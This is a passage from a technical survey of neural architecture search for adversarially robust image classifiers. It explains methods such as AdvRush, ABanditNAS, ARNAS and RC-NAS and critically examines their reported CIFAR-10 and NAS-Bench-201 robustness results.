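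The first is a certified bound. For each operation, the program computes a lower and an upper limit on the output over every allowed perturbation of the input. It then chains these limits to get limits for the whole network. These depend on the architecture weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten them. Suppose that under attack one operation's output can vary by ±0.2 and another's by ±1.0. Changing their weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the possible variation in their weighted sum from ±0.6 to ±0.36.

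The second measure takes less computation. It uses the Jacobian J, the table of rates at which each output changes with each colour value. For a small ℓ∞ perturbation, the change in output k is at most about

$$|f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x)|\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\,\|J_k(x)\|_1$$

where ‖J_k(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rates for that output. If the sum is 20, a perturbation of 8/255 can move the output by about 0.63. The measure has a loophole, because halving all of a network's outputs halves the bound without changing a single classification. Only the ordinary loss in the objective discourages this.

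The search took four days on one GPU with the certified bound and a day or less with the Jacobian. Hosseini and colleagues report averages over five runs for networks with 3.5 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the certified-bound version had 59.93% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 and 97.42% on clean images. The Jacobian version had 59.47% and 97.50%.

These numbers are inconsistent. The paper describes 600 epochs of training after the search but does not mention adversarial training. Networks trained without it normally score close to zero under PGD at this budget. With adversarial training, a clean accuracy of 97% would be extraordinarily high, since the WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images reached only 93.25%. Either the attack failed, or the clean and robust figures come from networks trained in different ways.

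The comparisons have problems too. Hosseini and colleagues tested no hand-designed network under attack. They ran FGSM at 2/255, but the RobNet scores they list beside their own are identical to those Guo and colleagues published for 8/255. Ou and colleagues tested an adversarially trained DSRNA network, which scored 44.87% under AutoAttack, 2.59 points below DenseNet-121. Their version had only 2.0 million parameters, so it may not be the network that Hosseini and colleagues tested.

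The certified bounds are more trustworthy, since no attack can lower them. On CIFAR-10, the certified-bound version has an average certified ℓ∞ bound of 0.0049, about twice that of RobNet-large. But this is only about 1.25/255, less than a sixth of the usual perturbation budget, and the search maximised this same quantity.

### AdvRush: penalising a sharply curved loss

Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, looked for designs whose loss changes smoothly around each image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

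$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g is the gradient with respect to the colour values and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. In a direction with curvature λ, the last term is then about 1.5λ, so a curvature of 1 adds 1.5 to the loss and a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.15.

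The full Hessian would have 3,072 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Mok and colleagues instead compare the gradient at two points:

$$R=\big\|\nabla_x L(x+h\,z)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|$$

Here z is a unit vector in the direction of the FGSM attack, and h is 1.5. This step changes each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 7/255, which is close to the usual attack budget. If the loss were linear along this path, the two gradients would be equal and R would be zero. The search uses ordinary training, so it needs no PGD. It runs for 50 epochs without the penalty and 10 with it.

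The theorem behind AdvRush's penalty applies to different sets of weights for a single architecture. If two sets have the same ordinary loss and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the set with higher curvature has a higher worst-case loss. AdvRush uses this result to compare different architectures, which the theorem does not cover.

Mok and colleagues gave all the networks in their comparison, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the same seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. They report that the AdvRush network scored 50.04% under AutoAttack, 3.04 points higher than RobNet-free. In the later test by Ou and colleagues, AdvRush scored 49.28% with 4.2 million parameters, 0.72 points higher than RobNet-free and 1.82 higher than DenseNet-121.

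To measure how much the penalty contributes, Mok (2021) compared AdvRush with a 60-epoch DARTS search without the penalty, in a supplement to the AdvRush paper. Under 20-step PGD, AdvRush's network scored 53.07% and the plain search's network scored 52.03%. A

search that used PGD, but ran for only 50 epochs, produced a network that scored 46.87%.

The supplement also reports a repeat of the adversarial training with a different weight decay, in which DenseNet-121 scored 51.15%, the DARTS network 53.14% and AdvRush 54.61%. The DARTS search ignored robustness, yet its network's lead over DenseNet-121 was more than half as large as AdvRush's. The ranking of the other networks is less stable. PDARTS, a later version of DARTS, scored 3.07 points below DARTS here but 0.87 above it in the test by Ou and colleagues.

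### ABanditNAS and DONAS

*Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of plays. Its method, ABanditNAS, chooses among nine operations on each of 60 connections, which gives 9⁶⁰ possible designs. The operations include denoising blocks and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a particular angle.

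In each epoch, the program picks one operation for every connection, trains the resulting network on FGSM examples and measures its accuracy on held-out images. It credits this accuracy to all 60 chosen operations. Each operation then has a lower and an upper value:

$$s_{\pm}=m\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

where m is a running average of the operation's accuracy, n is the number of times the program has chosen it and N is the total number of trials. The program favours operations with a low lower value, which are often those it has tried least. After three trials per remaining operation, it deletes the one with the lowest upper value on each connection. The whole search takes 132 epochs, which needed less than two hours on one graphics processor.

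The rule may delete good operations. After 27 trials in total, the square-root term is 1.48 for an operation with three trials and 1.15 for one with five. If the program records accuracy as a fraction, an operation with 35% accuracy over five trials has an upper value of 1.50, and one with 25% over three trials has 1.73. The program would delete the more accurate operation because it had more trials.

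The ten-cell network has 5.2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it scored 58.74% under seven-step PGD and 50.51% under 20-step PGD. The hand-designed baseline, a wide residual network with 45.9 million parameters, scored 50.0% and 45.8%, figures Chen and colleagues took from an earlier paper. They say that their own results were unstable and that the ones they reported were the best they obtained.

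Stronger attacks removed the lead. Ou and colleagues measured accuracies of 45.73% under 100-step PGD, 29.31% under the self-adjusting version of PGD and 16.03% under AutoAttack. Their clean and 20-step figures match the original paper's to two decimal places, so they probably tested the released model. The model's true robust accuracy is at most 16.03%, far below that of an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training.

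DONAS (Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search) treats the problem as a game between classifiers and attackers. Each side has a pool of trained models, and the program calculates the best probabilities for choosing from each pool. It then searches for a new classifier that does well against the current mix of attackers, trains a new attacker against the current mix of classifiers, and adds both to the pools. A mix can be more robust than any single member. For example, if one classifier scores 60% against the first attacker and 30% against the second, and another does the reverse, choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected 45% against either attacker. The published tests use FGSM and PGD. A mixture should also be tested with an attack designed for the whole mixture, because an attacker can look for perturbations that fool several members at once.

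### ARNAS: different cells near the input and the output

Most cell-based searches repeat the same cell throughout the network. Ou and colleagues let the cells in the last third differ from the earlier ones. In their ARNAS networks, the earlier cells mostly use separable convolutions, and the later ones mostly use dilated convolutions with no skip connections.

They also changed how the search balances clean and adversarial loss. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the gradients of the two losses, the program picks the weight c between 0 and 1 that makes cθ₁ + (1 − c)θ₂ as short as possible. Suppose θ₁ is (3, 1) and θ₂ is (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 2), and a small step against that direction leaves the second loss unchanged. The shortest combination has c = 0.25 and equals (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

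The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for ARNAS and ten other networks, all adversarially trained with seven-step PGD. DARTS and PDARTS search only for ordinary accuracy. RACL limits how fast the output can change with the input, and NADAR adds searched branches to an existing network.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 84.09% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
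| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | 3.3 million | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| PDARTS | 3.4 million | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | 2.0 million | 80.93% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 5.2 million | 90.64% | 50.51% | 16.03% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 million | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| RACL | 3.6 million | 83.97% | 52.13% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 million | 85.59% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
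| NADAR | 4.4 million | 86.23% | 53.43% | 50.44% |
| ARNAS | 4.5 million | 85.92% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

PDARTS scores about the same as RobNet-free and RACL, and only 0.76 points below AdvRush. For those three methods, searching for robustness added little over an ordinary search like PDARTS. ARNAS scores clearly higher, but it also uses 1.27 billion operations per image, nearly twice as many as AdvRush or NADAR.

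The extra computation comes from the channel widths. Standard cell-based networks double the number of channels each time the image shrinks, in the ratio 1:2:4. ARNAS uses 1:2:2 and starts wider to keep the parameter count similar. With one kind of cell and the standard ratio, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.82%. Using different cells at the end raised this to 52.36%, and changing the ratio as well raised it to 55.87%.

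Most of the gain thus appeared when the widths changed. The arrangement of cells also mattered at the new ratio. Putting the later cells first gave 52.51%, and putting them in the middle gave 50.74%. But Ou and colleagues did not report a result for a network with only one kind of cell at the 1:2:2 ratio, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of using different cells from the effect of wider early layers.

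The design transferred well to CIFAR-100, where it scored 29.54% under 20-step PGD, compared with 21.44% for a ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, Ou and colleagues emphasise its score of 50.00% under FGSM, a one-step attack, compared with 27.82% for a wide residual network. Under 20-step PGD, however, ARNAS scored only 21.49%, below the wide residual network's 24.83%. Such a large drop suggests that ARNAS had learned to resist the one-step attack in particular.

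### Evolutionary searches in 2026

An evolutionary search makes random changes to its best designs and keeps the changes that help. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) argue that adversarial training during the search hides what the architecture contributes, so they gave each candidate 10 to 30 minutes of ordinary training and tested it with the FGSM attack. They ran the search five times on CIFAR-10, each time for 100 generations of four new candidates, starting from NSGA-Net, a design from an earlier evolutionary search.

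After a warm-up on clean accuracy alone, the fitness of a candidate is

$$F=\frac{17\,C\,A}{C+16A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. The best candidate had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, for a fitness of 0.798. Raising A to 50% would have increased its fitness only to 0.838, so the formula gives robustness rather little weight once A is moderately high.

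Valentim and colleagues then trained NERO-Net and NSGA-Net ten times each. With ordinary training, 47.88% of NERO-Net's correct classifications remained correct under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net. Under 20-step PGD, the figures were 0.13% and zero. After adversarial training, NERO-Net classified 33.96% of all test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net, although NERO-Net has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. The 40% robust accuracy that the paper's abstract gives for NERO-Net counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

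In this experiment, resistance to FGSM after ordinary training did not reliably predict robustness after adversarial training. NERO-Net did better than NSGA-Net under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, scoring about 60% over all images compared with about 52%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs different training settings, but they have not yet tested such settings with adversarial training. Their comparison includes no hand-designed network.

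*ResNet-GA*, a two-page student abstract by Wang, Liao and Liu, describes a simpler search. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good designs, chooses the number of channels at each stage of a small residual network. The search trains each candidate on clean images and on adversarial examples prepared in advance. On CIFAR-10, the network from the FGSM search scored 22.9% under FGSM with 602,000 parameters, while the hand-designed ResNet-44 scored 20.8% with 671,000.

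A search on clean images alone reached 22.5%, so the adversarial examples contributed at most 0.4 points. On Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the network found by the FGSM search scored 28.4% under FGSM, below ResNet-44's 29.6%. The abstract doesn't report the perturbation budget, the number of runs, or any results under PGD or AutoAttack.

### Baselines, random designs and repeated runs

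A baseline with the same number of parameters can still be unfair. Ou and colleagues list ResNet-18 at 37.67 million operations per image, about a fifteenth of what the version normally used on CIFAR-10 needs. The figure fits the ImageNet version, which shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height in the first layers. Either they used the wrong version for small images, or they miscounted the operations. If only the count is wrong, the baseline used about as much computation as the DARTS network and less than half as much as ARNAS.

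Another control would be to fully train designs drawn at random from the same space, which would separate the effect of the search from that of the space. The papers on RobNets, DSRNA, ABanditNAS, ARNAS and NERO-Net report no such test. RobNet-free came from a filtered random sample, and Guo and colleagues say they chose representative designs rather than the best ones. The nearest substitute is the DARTS control for AdvRush, in which the robustness penalty added about one point.

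Differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. Over ten training runs, the AutoAttack scores in the NERO-Net study had standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.86 points. Guo et al. and Ou et al. report only one value for each network. Ou et al. ran their search four times, but they used the repeats to study which operations it tended to select. The 0.72-point difference between AdvRush and RobNet-free could easily be noise, but the 5.2-point difference between ARNAS and DenseNet-121 probably is not.

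The training method can matter more than the architecture. Guo and colleagues' baseline WRN-28-10 scored 46.90% under 100-step PGD. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES, weight averaging and early stopping, also without extra data, and it scored 54.44% under the stronger AutoAttack. This hand-designed network improved by at least 7.5 points and beat every searched network in the table. ARNAS comes within 1.8 points of it with an eighth of the parameters and a simpler training method, which makes it the most promising of the searched designs, but Ou and colleagues did not test it with Rebuffi and colleagues' training method.

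## Exhaustive measurements of small architecture spaces

An architecture search tests a limited number of candidates and returns the best one, so it does not show how good the rest of the space is. If the best network scores 50%, a typical one might score 30% or 49%. Measuring every network in a small space shows the full range of scores, and anyone can then test a search algorithm by looking up the stored results instead of training networks.

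Two groups have exhaustively measured robustness in small architecture spaces, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. After adversarial training, robust accuracy varies by tens of percentage points across the whole space but by only about one point among the best designs. Most designs that do well on clean images also do well under attack.

### The NAS-Bench-201 space

Both groups used the architecture space from *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), which was designed for comparing search algorithms fairly. Earlier papers had used different spaces and training settings, so a better result could come from either of these rather than the search algorithm.

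Every network in the space has the same skeleton of one convolution followed by three stages of five identical cells. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and a fixed residual block between stages halves the width and height of the image. Only the cell varies between networks. It has four nodes, and each node receives a connection from every earlier one, for a total of six. Each connection carries a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, 3 × 3 average pooling, a skip connection or nothing.

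These choices give 15,625 cells, but many of them define the same network. For example, if nothing connects the two middle nodes, swapping their roles doesn't change the network. Removing duplicates leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

The networks differ in size as well as wiring, because only the convolutions have many weights. Putting a 3 × 3 convolution on one connection adds 5 × 9 × (16² + 32² + 64²), or about 242,000, weights across the whole network, while a 1 × 1 convolution adds about 27,000. The largest network has about 1.5 million weights. The smallest has about 70,000, nearly all of them in the skeleton.

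Dong and Yang trained the networks on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They published the trained weights along with the accuracies, so later researchers could attack the networks without training them again.

### Results with ordinary training

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 of these trained networks with FGSM, PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD and Square Attack, each at several perturbation budgets.

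The most informative comparison covers 408 networks with the same number of parameters. Their robust accuracy, averaged over attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40%. Because the networks also had the same training, this difference must come mainly from which operations the cell uses and where.

However, networks without adversarial training usually score close to zero under PGD at 8/255, and the average includes much smaller budgets. Much of the 19-point spread therefore probably comes from smaller perturbations or weaker attacks. The rankings also carried over poorly between datasets. Under the multi-step attacks, the correlations were near zero or negative, so a design that resisted PGD well on one dataset was no more likely to do so on another.

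### Results with adversarial training

Wu and colleagues trained the same 6,466 designs from scratch three times on each of the three datasets, using seven-step PGD at 8/255 for 50 epochs. The roughly 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 GPU-hours per run. The team tested each network with FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and with AutoAttack at 8/255. They also used these measurements to test their kernel scores.

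Reported CIFAR-10 accuracies under FGSM range from about 40% to 70%. This range probably refers to a budget of 3/255, since its upper end matches the best result at that budget. In 125 of the 15,625 cells, all three connections into the output node are empty, so the network gives every image the same answer and scores 10%, well below the reported range.

The best network had 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The ten best cells were similar, with a 3 × 3 convolution on most connections and a skip connection on the fourth, which in the benchmark's usual numbering runs straight from the cell's input to its output, as in a residual network. A cell with five 3 × 3 convolutions and one skip connection gives a network of about 1.3 million weights, close to the maximum. Network size therefore explains part of the 30-point range, and it also confounds Guo and colleagues'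 finding that dense cells are more robust.

Wu and colleagues then ran three search algorithms on the stored results, letting each look up 150 networks. The table gives averages over 100 runs for two of the algorithms. Random search keeps the best network it draws. Local search repeatedly moves to a better design among the neighbours of its current one.

| Method | Accuracy used to choose | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
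|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the space | – | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |
| Local search | PGD, 8/255 | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Local search | Clean | 79.6% | 69.2% | 47.8% |
| Random search | PGD, 8/255 | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Random search | Clean | 77.9% | 67.6% | 47.0% |

The best of 150 random designs should rank about 43rd out of 6,466 on average. It scored only 1.1 points below the top network, so the best designs are nearly equal. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the highest of thousands of measurements is likely to be inflated by luck. Three runs per network reduce this effect but do not remove it.

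Wu and colleagues conclude that searching on robust accuracy finds more robust networks than searching on clean accuracy. The advantage at 8/255 is 0.3 points for local search and 0.1 for random search, but at 3/255 the searches on clean accuracy did slightly better. A search on clean accuracy would thus have found a design almost as robust as the best one. This agrees with PDARTS's strong results in Ou and colleagues' comparison.

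### Whether rankings survive adversarial training

The two datasets cover the same designs, so the rankings can be compared directly. Wu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between network i's places in the two rankings. If five networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on clean accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on robust accuracy, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

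The table shows how well each measurement on CIFAR-10 predicts the ranking under PGD after adversarial training. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Measurement | Training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | Ordinary | 0.937 |
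| PGD accuracy | Ordinary | 0.382 |

The ranking of architectures by PGD accuracy after ordinary training mostly does not hold after adversarial training. The clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks predicts robustness after adversarial training much better than their PGD accuracy does. Wu and colleagues also found that the best designs differ notably between the two datasets.

A likely reason is that nearly all ordinarily trained networks fail under PGD at 8/255, so their ranking depends on tiny differences between accuracies near zero. A network that labels every image "cat" can even rank above an accurate one, because it scores 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set under any attack, while an accurate network without adversarial training may score close to 0%. Valentim and colleagues had a similar problem in their evolutionary search, where networks that predicted one class for almost every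 image appeared highly robust, so they added a rule to penalise such networks.

Clean and robust accuracy were less closely linked after ordinary training than after adversarial training. In Jung and colleagues' data, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.322 with PGD accuracy and 0.891 with FGSM accuracy. Adversarial training also made rankings much more stable across datasets. Wu and colleagues report that robust rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 are highly correlated, which would allow a researcher to search on a small dataset and use the result on a larger one.

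High correlations over a whole space can hide disagreement at the top, because the many poor networks are easy to tell from the good ones. With 6,466 networks, a ρ of 0.985 still means that the two rankings typically differ by about 320 places (root mean square). Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agree well among the weaker designs but less well among the stronger ones. They take this as a reason to search on robust accuracy, but the stronger designs have such similar scores that choosing the wrong one loses little.

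### Searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training

The NAS-Bench-201 cells are much smaller than the networks people normally use. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared full-size networks, all with ordinary training. Some came from search methods that aim for clean accuracy, such as DARTS, PDARTS and NSGA-Net. The others were hand-designed and included two ResNets, two DenseNets and a VGG network. The attacks used a budget of 8/255, and PGD took ten steps.

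The table gives the highest accuracy in each group. Flowers-102 is a set of 8,189 flower photographs in 102 categories. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

| Dataset | Hand-designed, FGSM | Searched, FGSM | Hand-designed, PGD | Searched, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.53% | 66.08% | 26.21% | 11.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.90% | 34.93% | 7.37% | 3.09% |
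| Flowers-102 | 72.16% | 64.47% | 27.59% | 19.29% |
| ImageNet | 61.89% | 59.56% | 10.46% | 6.48% |

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that searched networks resist weak attacks better on small datasets, while hand-designed networks are more robust under stronger attacks and on larger or more difficult datasets. This pattern has exceptions. On ImageNet, hand-designed networks lead under PGD because of the DenseNets, and the best searched network in the table beat both ResNets and the VGG network. On Flowers-102, DARTS beat every hand-designed network except VGG.

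EfficientNet is a larger exception. Its developers started from a searched network and increased its depth and width by a fixed rule. The B4 version, with 19 million parameters, scored 16.99% under PGD on ImageNet, 6.5 points above the best hand-designed network. Larger versions scored lower, and Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that adding parameters stops helping at about 20 million. But they used 224 × 224 pixel images for every version, whereas EfficientNet normally increases image size with network size. The lower scores may be partly due to images that were too small.

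The attack scores are doubtful. NSGA-Net scores 11.10% under ten-step PGD here, but when Valentim and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way, none of its correct classifications survived 20 steps. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 scores 2.41% under PGD but 21.65% under the self-adjusting version with ten restarts, which should be the stronger attack. This may be because the self-adjusting version stops once the top label is wrong, which can leave the correct label in the top five. The differences between networks may therefore show how hard each one is to attack with these settings rather than how many adversarial examples it has.

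The searched and hand-designed networks also differed in training, because Devaguptapu and colleagues either used weights released by each network's developers or trained the network until it matched its published accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the searched networks had about 97% clean accuracy and the hand-designed ones about 94%. The training recipe that produced the extra accuracy may also have affected robustness. Exhaustive studies avoid this problem by training every network the same way.

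Most of the robust searches did not compare their results with random designs, but one small experiment did. Four cells drawn at random from the DARTS space and given standard training averaged 14.47% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The cells that DARTS and two of its successors found in the same space scored between 7.09% and 9.84%. The random cells varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.70 points, and their clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than that of the searched cells. Combining several small random networks raised PGD accuracy to 21.68%, still below the 24.27% of a single ResNet-18.

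These results do not show which networks would be more robust after adversarial training. In Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests, DenseNet-121 beat PDARTS by almost 15 points under PGD. When Ou and colleagues adversarially trained both networks in the same way, PDARTS beat DenseNet-121 by 1.06 points under AutoAttack.

### Larger networks and later uses

Researchers cannot train every possible wide residual network, so they have to sample. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) covers more than 1,200 adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The study varied the residual block type and the depth and width of each of the three stages, and tested the networks with four attacks, including AutoAttack at 8/255. It also used several training losses, which helps show whether a design's advantage depends on the loss. Such a sample can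 reveal trends in depth and width, but it cannot establish which design is best or the full range of results.

Valentim and colleagues cite another study of wide residual networks, which suggests that making the last stage shallower and narrower can improve robustness. This is consistent with the ARNAS result that the score rose most when the designers moved channels from the later stages to the early ones. An exhaustive study of NAS-Bench-201 could not have detected this effect, because every network in it has five cells per stage and doubles its channels at each new stage.

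The fixed skeleton also limits which search methods can use the data. Valentim and colleagues note that Jung and colleagues' results are useful only to methods that search the same cells and operations, and their own 2026 search uses a more flexible space. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, still describes the adversarially trained dataset as a common evaluation framework for future work.

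Other researchers still use the original clean accuracies. *ZAPS* (2026) tests a way of combining 13 scores that estimate a network's accuracy without training it, and a run takes about five seconds on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, the individual scores' rank correlations with clean accuracy range from −0.27 to 0.78. Because clean accuracy after ordinary training predicts robust accuracy well in this space, the best score should also be useful for choosing robust designs. If that score's correlation of 0.78 and the 0.970 in Wu and colleagues' data held over the same networks, its correlation with robust accuracy would have to lie between about 0.60 and 0.91.

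It is not known whether the same rankings hold for large networks. The best small network scored 48.2% under PGD, while RobustBench lists a WRN-94-16 with 73.71% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The WRN-94-16 was trained with 300 million generated images, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the original training sets, with random crops and flips. Their 50-epoch schedule might also favour designs that learn quickly. Longer training or more data could change the rankings, especially among the top networks, which are only about a point apart. Both exhaustive datasets use only images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so their results do not show whether the preferred cells would work on photographs of normal size.

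## Experiments with reinforcement-learning controllers

Wu and colleagues could test search algorithms by looking up stored results because their space holds only 6,466 networks. Most choices in adversarial training come from far larger sets, where nobody can measure every option, and a controller is one way to decide which to try next.

Researchers have trained controllers to choose the network's architecture, the augmentations for each training image and the strength of the attack during training. On CIFAR-10, the credible gains over a good fixed choice are at most about two points of robust accuracy. The largest reported gains come from a study whose attack results are inconsistent. Most of the comparisons also lack the most useful control, a policy that picks at random from the same options.

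### How a controller learns

The state is the information the controller receives before it chooses, such as the image it has to augment. The action is its choice, and the reward is a number that measures how well the choice worked. The policy gives each action a probability in each state. A bandit method such as ABanditNAS needs no state, because the choice is the same every time.

The usual training method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward. After taking action a in state s and receiving reward r, the program makes the update

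$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where π is the policy, η is the learning rate and b is the baseline, usually an average of other rewards. A reward above the baseline makes the action more likely, and a reward below it makes the action less likely. The program needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient, so the method works for choices such as the number of PGD steps.

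Suppose a controller chooses between two operations that give networks with robust accuracies of 50% and 44%. A softmax turns the operations' scores into probabilities, and both scores start at 0, so each probability is 0.5. The baseline b is 47% and the learning rate η is 10. If the controller picks the first operation, r − b is 0.03. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the chosen operation's score and −0.5 for the other's, so the scores move to 0.15 and −0.15, and the first operation's probability rises to 57%. If the controller picks the second operation instead, r − b is −0.03 and the scores move to the same values.

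Without the baseline, picking the first operation would raise its probability to more than 99%, and picking the second would cut the first one's probability to about 1%. The average change in the scores is the same with or without a baseline, but without one the controller may settle on whichever operation it tries first.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le introduced architecture search with a reinforcement-learning controller in a paper presented in 2017, using clean accuracy on held-out images as the reward. Their work inspired AutoAugment, according to *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). AutoAugment trains a new network almost to convergence for every policy it tries, and the search takes thousands of GPU-hours even with small networks and reduced datasets. A reward based on robust accuracy would take even more computation, because every candidate would need adversarial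 training. Later methods therefore either train each candidate very briefly or take the reward from the classifier while it is training.

### Choosing the architecture

In *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to shrink large networks. Their method, RC-NAS, starts from a wide residual network (the teacher) and returns a network with fewer parameters and a different shape.

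The state contains the depth and width of each of the teacher's stages and the computation the teacher needs per image. It also includes an estimate of how sensitive the teacher is to the attack:

$$\text{LIPS}=\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|_1}{\|x'-x\|_\infty}$$

Here f is the teacher, x is a clean image and x′ is the attacked version. If an attack of 8/255 changes the teacher's outputs by a total of 0.6, the ratio is about 19.

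For each stage, the action sets how much of the depth and width to keep and whether the stage first halves the size of its input. It also decides whether to use the residual block from RobustResNet, a family of networks that researchers designed by fixed rules. The reward for a network that stays within the compute budget is

$$r=C(2-C)\,\frac{A}{A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where A and A_teacher are the robust accuracies of the new network and the teacher. C appears to be the share of the teacher that the controller removes, although the paper also uses the letter for the share that remains.

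The formula rewards compression heavily. If the teacher's robust accuracy is 50%, a candidate that removes half of the teacher and reaches 55% has a reward of 0.75 × 1.1, or 0.825. A candidate that removes 60% and only matches the teacher's accuracy has a reward of 0.84, so training pushes the controller toward the smaller, less robust network. Networks over the compute budget also receive a penalty that grows during training until their reward is fixed at −1.

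Training has two levels. At each step of the first, meta-training, the program draws a random combination of dataset, attack and teacher, and the controller proposes a network. The program trains this network adversarially for five epochs and measures its robust accuracy on 256 held-out images. Meta-training covers 500 networks and takes about 45 hours. In the second level, the controller works only on the target task for ten iterations, which takes 3 to 9.5 hours.

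The rewards are noisy. With 256 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can easily reverse the ranking of two similar networks. The update in Wang and colleagues' paper has no baseline, which makes the controller more sensitive to this noise. Five epochs of training may also favour designs that learn quickly.

They also offer a theoretical argument, which builds on earlier work on two-layer networks. In that work, each neuron's weights are the sum of a useful feature and a "dense mixture" of many other features, which attackers can exploit. If v_i is the mixture in neuron i after adversarial training, the theorem states that

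$$\max_i\|v_i^{\text{compressed}}\|_2\;\le\;\max_i\|v_i^{\text{full}}\|_2$$

In the proof, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound for both networks and multiply it by a constant, which is 1 for the full network and between 0 and 1 for the compressed one. But a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller mixture. The argument also depends on the controller removing mostly mixtures and keeping the useful features, which they infer from the reward but do not prove.

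The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The RC-NAS networks have about half as many parameters as their teachers and slightly fewer than the RobustResNets.

| Approximate operations per image | Teacher | RobustResNet | RC-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 51.66% | 54.42% | 57.66% |
| 10 billion | 51.97% | 55.49% | 58.68% |
| 20 billion | 52.63% | 55.84% | 59.21% |
| 40 billion | 52.80% | 56.29% | 59.98% |

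RC-NAS's lead of 3.2 to 3.7 points over RobustResNet at equal compute would be large for an architecture search, but the two columns may come from different tests. The RobustResNet scores for the three smaller budgets are identical to those in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, where the attacks had full access to the network under test. The published RC-NAS procedure instead computes the perturbed test images on the teacher, then tests the compressed network on them. This would inflate the RC-NAS scores, because images made to fool one network usually fool another less often.

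Some of the attack results are also inconsistent. On TinyImageNet, the 20-billion RC-NAS network scores 22.79% under 20-step PGD and 28.55% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the stronger test. On CIFAR-10, the smallest RC-NAS network scores 86.32% on clean images, 61.05% under PGD at 4/255 and 60.15% at 16/255. A working attack that lowers accuracy by 25 points at 4/255 should lower it by more than one further point at 16/255. These results do not establish that RC-NAS is more robust than RobustResNet.

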